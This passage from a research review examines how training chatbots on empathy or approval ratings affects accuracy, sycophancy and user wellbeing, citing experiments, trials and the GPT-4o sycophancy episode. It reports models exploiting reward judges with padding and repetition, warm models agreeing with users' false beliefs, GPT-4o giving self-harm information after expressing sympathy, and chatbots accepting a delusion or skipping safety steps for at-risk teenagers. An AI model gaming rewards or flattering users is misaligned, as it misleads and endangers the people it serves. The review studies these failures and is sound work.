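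Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where conflicts fell by 23 percentage points, and jargon, where they fell by 17. Conflicts over length fell by only 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. Conflicts over sycophancy and lists rose slightly, though these changes could be due to chance. The reward models had not been overrating sycophancy or lists, so penalising these features moved the models away from people's preferences. A developer who penalises warm phrases on the assumption that the reward model overrates them could make the same mistake.

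Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models on fixed pairs but did not train a chatbot with them, which leaves open whether such training would cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for length. The average reply shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it.

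Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere or made replies worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply in the set, because the trained chatbot writes replies that aren't in it. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. Twelve measured a gain in trained or selected replies but didn't track whether other biases had grown.

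Testing a correction for length bias across all replies can be misleading. One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all replies from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same question, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter replies, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The same-question comparison is the one that affects a chatbot's behaviour, because training rewards it for one reply over another to the same message.

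*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) offers a less formal example from conversation. While training models to continue human dialogues, the researchers found that their LLM judge gave high scores to very long replies, needless reaffirmation, superfluous questions and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns. When they added a reward based on length, the model learned other exploits. All of these worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had considered too expensive to use in training. Some of the exploits look like crude versions of empathic listening, in which a helper repeats and affirms what someone has said.

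In emotional conversations, the most worrying substitution would be a penalty on length that made replies more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. Telling someone tactfully that they may have hurt a friend takes more words than telling them they did nothing wrong, so a penalty meant to reduce padding could favour replies that simply agree. The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the small Llama model, but that model's training prompts were general, not accounts of personal conflicts.

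## Experiments that train models to be warmer

If raters favour warm replies, a chatbot trained on their choices will probably become warmer. That would do little harm if only the tone changed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether the content of the answers changes too. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. The models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

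The rewriting instructions appear in a preprint of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). GPT-4o had to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend would, with reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we". It also had to preserve every factual detail and add little length. The researchers checked this by comparing 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o followed the instructions, the models were trained on replies that differed from the originals in style but not in factual content.

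The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, an old language model, to calculate how much more likely a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" than after phrases such as "The stranger said". People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer than the original models'.

### More errors, especially for sad or mistaken users

The researchers gave each model questions on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. They turned the medical exam questions into questions about a relative, and GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the relative increase was about 60%. The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, which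 probably reflects particular models under harder conditions.

Some of the errors sound friendly. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes a warm model that called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, where most models would dismiss the idea as a hoax. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up, said "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney, who took over after the resignation.

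The researchers then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, showed an attitude toward the chatbot, indicated how important the answer was, or guessed the answer incorrectly. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
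| Closeness, deference or superiority towards the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounted for most of the emotional effect, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. The figures for false beliefs come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on unmodified questions was 6.8 points. So only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user. The warm models would have made the other errors even if the user had not stated a false belief.

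If the woman with the scan had written that "suspicious" means cancer, she would be in a similar position to the users in the last row. But her main emotion is fear, which the researchers did not test.

### Warmth or fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A general loss of ability or safeguards therefore doesn't explain the errors.

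Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' averaged 877. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for about 0.5 points. With length held constant, warmth training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points.

In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' rates. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, any facts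 that GPT-4o dropped in the first rewrite were missing from both sets, so lost facts can't explain the difference between the warm and cold models.

However, a direct and concise style may itself help with factual questions. The gap between warm and cold models could therefore combine a cost of warmth with a benefit of directness. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison, a model trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters, built on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. These are the averages across the three models:

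| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% |
| Empathy of counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

In the honesty test, users press a model for falsehoods, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was staged. On average, training on warm rewrites did no more damage than training on the original replies, and it made the models' counselling much more empathic. Shi and colleagues conclude that the losses came from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not from the warmth.

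That conclusion is too strong, because their comparison also has gaps. The original replies came from old versions of ChatGPT, and rewriting them may have improved them in ways unrelated to tone. The questions on misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice here, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found little loss on structured tests. On trivia, which required a written answer, the warm version scored 4 points lower than the version trained on the original replies in two of the three models, but 9 points higher in the third. A separate test of sycophancy could hardly have detected an increase, because all three models sided with the user's stated opinion at least 93% of the time before training.

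Shi and colleagues also trained small models on ten times as many conversations, which could have done more general damage. Their result shows that a warmth experiment needs this comparison, but not that warmth was harmless in the larger models, whose cold versions mostly kept their accuracy.

Prompting a model to be warm provides another check, since it involves no training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such prompting also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. The drop was up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues gave two models eight instructions, including the "closest friend" one from the earlier study. The table compares four of these instructions.

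| Model and instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain and accurate | 3.67 | 73% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first, warm where appropriate | 3.79 | 73% | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, closest friend | 4.34 | 62% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, deeply compassionate | 4.73 | 72% | 81% | 74% |
| Llama-8b, plain and accurate | 3.47 | 66% | 74% | 55% |
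| Llama-8b, accuracy first, warm where appropriate | 3.78 | 68% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama-8b, closest friend | 4.67 | 69% | 58% | 43% |
| Llama-8b, deeply compassionate | 4.69 | 70% | 68% | 52% |

Warmth can evidently reduce accuracy even without fine-tuning, which is evidence against attributing the whole loss to the training conversations. The size of the loss depends on more than the amount of warmth. With GPT-4o-mini, the compassionate instruction produced more empathy than the friend instruction and reduced trivia accuracy far less. With Llama-8b, the two produced equal empathy, but the friend instruction lowered accuracy by about 10 points more on misconceptions and 9 points more on medicine. Something in the friend persona besides its warmth must have caused part of the loss, perhaps its casual style. The instruction that put accuracy first did not reduce accuracy on these tests, but it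 raised empathy only slightly.

### Training on an empathy score

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate warm text, so no empathy rating influenced the result. Rewarding high ratings might do less damage, because raters can mark down errors they notice. It could also do more, because training for high scores may produce replies more agreeable than anything GPT-4o wrote for the imitation data.

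The warmth these researchers measured also differs from rater-judged empathy. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of single replies from 1 to 5, then paired replies to the same question and ranked the two by their median ratings. The GPT-2 warmth measure matched this ranking in only 31% of pairs, while GPT-4o as a judge matched it in 78%. The warmth study is therefore good evidence about a friendly persona but only indirect evidence about optimising an empathy rating.

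Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever scores well, more closely resembles training on raters' judgments of empathy. Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 500 steps with Wang and colleagues' PERM reward, in which an LLM judge scores empathy. The score for the model's counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%, while its scores on misconceptions and mathematics did not change.

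The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the fall in its score could easily be chance. The fall in trivia, on 500 questions, is somewhat less likely to be. But this was a single run, with no comparison model trained on the same messages for a different reward, so the empathy reward may not have caused the loss. The reward included a judgement of accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

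Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger experiment with better controls. For each of 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, they had Claude Opus write one set of scoring instructions that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. They trained a small Llama model separately on each set. The test messages contained claims that often needed some correction, and the researchers counted how often the model endorsed or failed to challenge them.

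For all 20 values, models rewarded for the value showed more of this inappropriate agreement than models rewarded for its opposite. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the value and its opposite was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training stopped.

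These 20 values are not typical, because the researchers chose them from 3,602 after a screening test suggested they would favour agreement. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The judge's instructions explain much of the result. Claude Opus wrote them without any mention of sycophancy in its prompt, yet those for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 6.0 points. In these cases the judge's definition of kindness already included agreement, and training made the model fit that definition.

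Human raters may not share that definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and found that the chosen replies were only slightly more agreeable than the rejected ones, often in cases where the user was right.

### Kind replies that disagree

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reply can become kinder without becoming more agreeable. It defined *receptiveness* as showing that one has considered another person's view while remaining free to disagree with it. The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting those where the top comment said they were.

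A language model rewrote the top comments to acknowledge the poster's perspective, stress common ground, hedge claims and put criticism in positive terms. It had to keep each comment's verdict, and an LLM judge found that it did in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites still scored much higher on common automatic measures of sycophancy, mostly because those measures count validation and positivity as sycophancy. A developer who used these measures to reduce flattery could therefore make a model less tactful.

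In a preregistered experiment, 200 people each compared five original replies with their receptive rewrites. The pool had 100 originals, half written by people and half by models, and all of them said the poster was in the wrong. On average, the rewrites were 6.5 words longer than the people's comments and 0.6 words shorter than the models' replies. The next table shows how much participants favoured the rewrite, with and without an adjustment for length. Participants rated quality from 1 to 7 and answered the other two questions on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite).

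| Question | Author of the original | Advantage of the rewrite | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the reply? | Person | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| How good is the reply? | Model | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Which would the poster listen to? | Person | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Which would the poster listen to? | Model | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Whose advice would you seek? | Person | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Whose advice would you seek? | Model | 0.20 | 0.20 |

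Raters can therefore reward a kind reply that tells someone they were wrong. Neither length nor sympathy for the poster explains the preference. Among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, the rewrites of people's comments gained slightly more, 1.66 points.

The large gains for people's comments reflect the harshness of the forum as much as the benefits of kindness. One comment in the dataset ends by telling a parent to grow up, and almost any polite rewrite would improve on that. For a developer, the relevant gains are those for models' replies, which were already fairly receptive and improved only slightly. The participants were also onlookers, who guessed whether the poster would listen. Because both replies in a pair gave the same verdict, the experiment can't show whether raters would choose a tactful "you were wrong" over a warm "you did nothing wrong".

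Isley and colleagues also tested whether making a model more receptive changes its verdicts. They presented 200 conflicts twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a story about "Person A", and compared how much blame the model assigned. Their deference score can be written as

deference = 0.5 + (share judged more leniently in the poster's words − share judged more harshly) / 2

A score of 0.5 means that the poster's point of view made no difference overall. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 0.56, lenient shifts outnumber harsh ones by 12 percentage points. When the models instead wrote their answers first and then revised only the tone, the scores were 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, even though both had become much more receptive. A kinder tone came with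 more lenient verdicts only when the model produced its verdict and tone together.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Warmth may inherently reduce accuracy in these experiments, or the loss may come from training data in which kindness and agreement usually occur together. Isley and colleagues' rewrites refute the strictest form of the first explanation, since they kept the original verdict and nearly the same length, and readers still preferred them. A weaker form could still be true of trained models, which have to produce the tone and the answer at once.

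Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn from text that links warmth with inaccuracy, and raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Both causes fit a learned association better than an inherent trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Fine-tuning on warm replies would then strengthen the whole pattern, including deference to users, which would explain how a model could become less accurate by imitating factually correct replies. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations probably contain few sad users with false beliefs, so the warm models had seen few examples of kind correction.

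A second training experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports this reading. They wrote warm replies to 4,803 questions similar to those in their tests and trained the same three models on them. With this better-matched data, scores on trivia, misconceptions and medicine stayed within 3 points of the original models'. But honesty under pressure from a user who wanted a falsehood fell in all three, from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek.

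In another version of this dataset, the tone depended on the task. Replies were direct for factual questions, firm with mistaken users, professional for medical questions and warm only for emotional support. Honesty was higher than with uniform warmth in all three models, at 42%, 51% and 62%. But this data taught the models to drop their warmth when they corrected someone, so we can't tell from it whether a model can learn to correct someone warmly, which is what a frightened user who has misread a scan report needs.

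Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four models on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users. The models stayed warm and became less likely to comply with harmful requests, but their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell modestly. The study did not test whether the models would correct a user's false belief.

The evidence so far favours a learned association, mainly because equally warm instructions had very different costs and because models could revise their tone without changing their verdicts. To separate the two readings properly, researchers would need to vary tone and correction independently in the training data:

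| Training replies | No mistaken users | Many mistaken users, whom the replies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Model A | Model B |
| Warm | Model C | Model D |

The same rewriting model should produce both tones at equal length, and people should check that the rewrites preserve the facts. Researchers would then test all four models with free-text questions from sad users who state false beliefs that did not appear in training. If warmth inherently reduces accuracy, D should make more errors than B, even though both learned from the same corrections. If the data causes the loss of accuracy, C should make more errors than A, but D should do as well as B. Researchers would also have to continue training D with users' empathy ratings as the reward, because a model that has learned to correct people kindly could unlearn it if users gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them.

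## Effects on users in trials and deployed systems

A warm chatbot that makes more mistakes could still be good for its users if feeling understood helps them more than the mistakes hurt. To find out, researchers have to measure outcomes other than empathy ratings, such as how lonely people are after a month or whether they apologise after an argument. In human therapy, clients who rate their therapist as empathic tend to do somewhat better, but that doesn't show that people benefit from a chatbot they find empathic.

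### Empathy that users barely noticed

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* tested three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach built on GPT-4o over six weeks, varying the coach's empathy while keeping the rest of its coaching as constant as possible. One version had instructions not to be empathic, and the standard version relied on the model's ordinary empathy. The third looked for cues such as self-criticism in users' messages and responded in ways that health professionals had used in earlier research. Participants talked to the coach every two days, switched versions each week, and reported their own step counts.

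Thirty-three people started, but the analysis covers only 13 of them, mostly because the others dropped out before they had tried all three versions. These were the averages:

| Measure | Non-empathic | Standard | Empathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
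| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants also rated the three versions similarly for empathy, although an LLM judge scored the non-empathic one clearly lower. In exit interviews, many said they hadn't noticed a difference, and one hadn't cared whether an exercise coach was empathic.

The study nevertheless concludes that empathy helped, mainly because intention and confidence improved faster with the empathic version than with the non-empathic one (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). The gap grew by 0.011 points a day, or about half a point over six weeks. But the researchers compared two versions with the non-empathic one on four measures, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. Of the 18 people who dropped out, 3 had last used the empathic version and 9 the non-empathic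 one, but a split that uneven could easily occur by chance.

The evidence on exercise itself is even weaker. Within a week, average steps rose by 99 with the empathic version and fell by 96 with the non-empathic one, with margins of error of roughly 800 and 1,300 steps. According to a review that the study cites, older chatbots raised activity by an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials. The study could therefore have missed an effect of empathy as large as the full benefit of those chatbots.

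If users benefit from empathy they don't notice, a developer who relied on users' empathy ratings would discard a useful change because the ratings hardly changed. Conversely, a developer who relied on the LLM judge would see a clear improvement in empathy and might release the new version even if users walked no further.

A larger body of evidence suggests that the second mistake is a real risk. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants. Each experiment compared a health chatbot that used a social skill, such as empathy, humour or small talk, with a version that used less of it or none.

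| Outcome | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' evaluation of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Social skills clearly made people like the chatbots more. Whether they improved health is unclear, because the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the effect on liking. The psychological benefit is more encouraging, but one of the psychological outcomes Qin and colleagues discuss is feeling emotionally validated, which is close to received empathy. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so few can have used chatbots as fluent as today's.

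### Therapy and companion chatbots

Trials of therapy chatbots measure symptoms directly. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a language model fine-tuned on mental health dialogues. After four weeks, people who had used Therabot had improved more than people on a waiting list, for several common conditions. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but it doesn't show that empathy was responsible, because the waiting-list group also went without the exercises, information and regular attention that Therabot provided.

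To isolate the effect of empathy, a trial would have to give everyone the same treatment and vary only how the chatbot responds to feelings. Failing that, researchers could ask users early on to rate how understood they feel and check whether the ratings predict later symptoms, adjusting for any prior improvement that could have raised the ratings.

The Therabot trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model screened for crises, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent and corrected false medical advice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an unsupervised chatbot would affect someone in danger.

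Companion chatbots are less focused on clinical treatment, and some people feel better after using them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

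Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the most informative experiment on what happens after the first few conversations. They made five versions of a Llama model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, or subtracting it, at different strengths. At the relationship-seeking extreme, the model was sociable, and it joked, simulated emotion and showed an interest in the user's life. At the relationship-avoiding extreme, it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100, averaged over the month.

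| Users' report | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| They felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |

The largest difference was in feeling understood, which is close to received empathy. Yet users found the friendlier versions no more helpful, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can raise received empathy without making people better off. The evidence is limited because the participants were ordinary adults who may have had little need of support, and because the friendlier versions differed in humour and self-disclosure as well as warmth.

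Users' preferences also changed. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Users felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

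Users liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and reacted less well to the most intense one. A developer who kept increasing warmth because raters preferred it at first could therefore go too far, even if the only goal were for users to like the model.

### Loneliness and dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. With daily use held constant, users of the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference was 0.04 points for the neutral voice, so the added expressiveness made no visible difference to loneliness. Expressiveness may have reduced emotional dependence more,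 since dependence was 0.11 points lower than with text for the engaging voice and 0.07 points lower for the neutral one.

People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the study. If longer use causes these problems, an engaging chatbot could do harm by keeping people talking, and the comparison that holds daily use constant would leave out that harm.

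It isn't clear that longer use causes worse outcomes, such as loneliness. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people choose how long to talk. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month went badly might both talk to the chatbot more and finish lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small drop in average loneliness over its course can't be attributed to ChatGPT.

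*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study, has the same problem. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to fictional and invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

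The estimated effect is very small. If a person were one standard deviation more engaged, their well-being would be expected to be about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. The researchers measured engagement, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so lower well-being may have led people to see their friends less and turn to a chatbot. Engagement at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end.

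These studies support a modest worry about dependence, but they don't show that companion chatbots generally make people lonely. Averages also miss some of what users describe. In interviews that Moore and colleagues cite, people valued a chatbot's unconditional acceptance, but some said it had become almost addictive, so the quality they liked also harmed them.

### Agreement that people like

The clearest evidence that people can prefer a harmful reply comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared how 11 language models and people responded to requests for personal advice, including some that involved deception or illegal acts. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since on general requests for advice,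 people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such agreement does. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. These are the effects of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

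| Participants' answer | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the agreeable reply higher than the critical one, even though it left them less willing to make up with the other person. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. Training on these quality ratings would make the chatbot more agreeable and, on this evidence, worse for the people around its users.

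The comparison exaggerates the influence of agreement because it included no neutral reply, so part of each gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers left one out because they found that people read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. But the imagined conflicts had a clear verdict, and the pattern was stronger there.

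Warmth itself was not the cause. In the first experiment, half the replies had a friendly, human-like tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they would make amends. This fits the evidence that a reply can be kind and still tell someone they were wrong. It also means developers can't fix the problem by making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder.

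In the second experiment, labelling the reply as AI-written didn't reduce its influence on participants' judgement either, although they trusted it less and rated it lower than participants who thought a person had written it. Agreement also had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as fair or honest.

### The GPT-4o update

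OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' ratings to the training reward and showed how a preference for agreement can get through a company's checks. OpenAI had tested each change separately, including new ways of using memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial.

The combined update also did well in the standard tests and in a small user trial that relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures resemble the signal the company had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on them. The trial was therefore badly suited to showing whether users liked the update for the wrong reasons.

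Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before launch, and it decided to go ahead because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

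In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

The episode concerned users' approval in general, not an empathy score. Users may give a thumbs-up for a correct answer or working code as easily as for a comforting sentence, so the case doesn't show that training on empathy ratings would have had the same result. OpenAI also described the model's behaviour but didn't measure how many users it harmed. The case does show that a large developer, with expert testers and several kinds of evaluation, released a model after users' ratings had concealed its main fault.

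### Replies to people in crisis

A reply to someone in crisis can be sympathetic and still be dangerous because of what it goes on to say. Moore and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, on ten messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Even with detailed instructions based on clinical guidelines, the models responded appropriately to signs of suicidal thinking only about 80% of the time, and the best models did so about 45% of the time for delusions. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately in 93% of cases across all the symptoms.

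In one test, a message mentioned a painful setback and then asked for information that the person could use to harm themselves. GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then supplied the information. That reply would have earned some credit on an empathy scale that measured concern. In another case, a person wrote that they were dead and couldn't understand why everyone was treating them normally. A chatbot on a commercial therapy platform validated the feeling but also accepted the delusion, responding that they seemed to be having difficult feelings "after passing away".

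Those models are now old, and ten messages are a small sample. Newer chatbots do better when the danger is plain. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested them on 112 invented cases that 50 clinicians had also assessed. The chatbots recognised most but not all emergencies from a single message that contained all the relevant facts, and they often treated milder problems as more urgent than they were.

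People in danger don't always give all the relevant facts. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current chatbots in more than 32,000 conversations with simulated teenagers, who might hint at a problem, refuse help or keep pressing after the chatbot declined a request. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped design the 22 safety criteria that an LLM judge applied. The researchers ran the conversations with and without an added prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence.

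| Type of failure | No added prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt greatly reduced behaviour it had told the chatbots to avoid, but it did not help them notice indirect signs of suicide risk. A developer can tell a model not to encourage dependence, but noticing a hint depends on interpreting what the teenager means. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. The judge's verdicts also agreed only fairly well with clinicians' on the responses where a criterion applied (0.66, where 1 is perfect). Without the prompt, overall failure rates ranged from 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

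Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, and 14% when the plan was complete. Recognising someone's distress, a large part of what empathy scales reward, therefore made little difference unless the chatbot also planned what to do about it.

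In 6% of cases, chatbots identified a risk in their reasoning but chose to skip or postpone a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One chatbot reasoned that the user didn't want to tell anyone, so it wouldn't push. Respecting a refusal is usually considerate, and a teenager who wants to keep a secret might well feel more understood by a chatbot that drops the subject. The study collected no empathy ratings, so this is a guess. If it is right, training on teenagers' own ratings would reward chatbots for dropping the subject.

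## Ways to repair or replace the empathy rating

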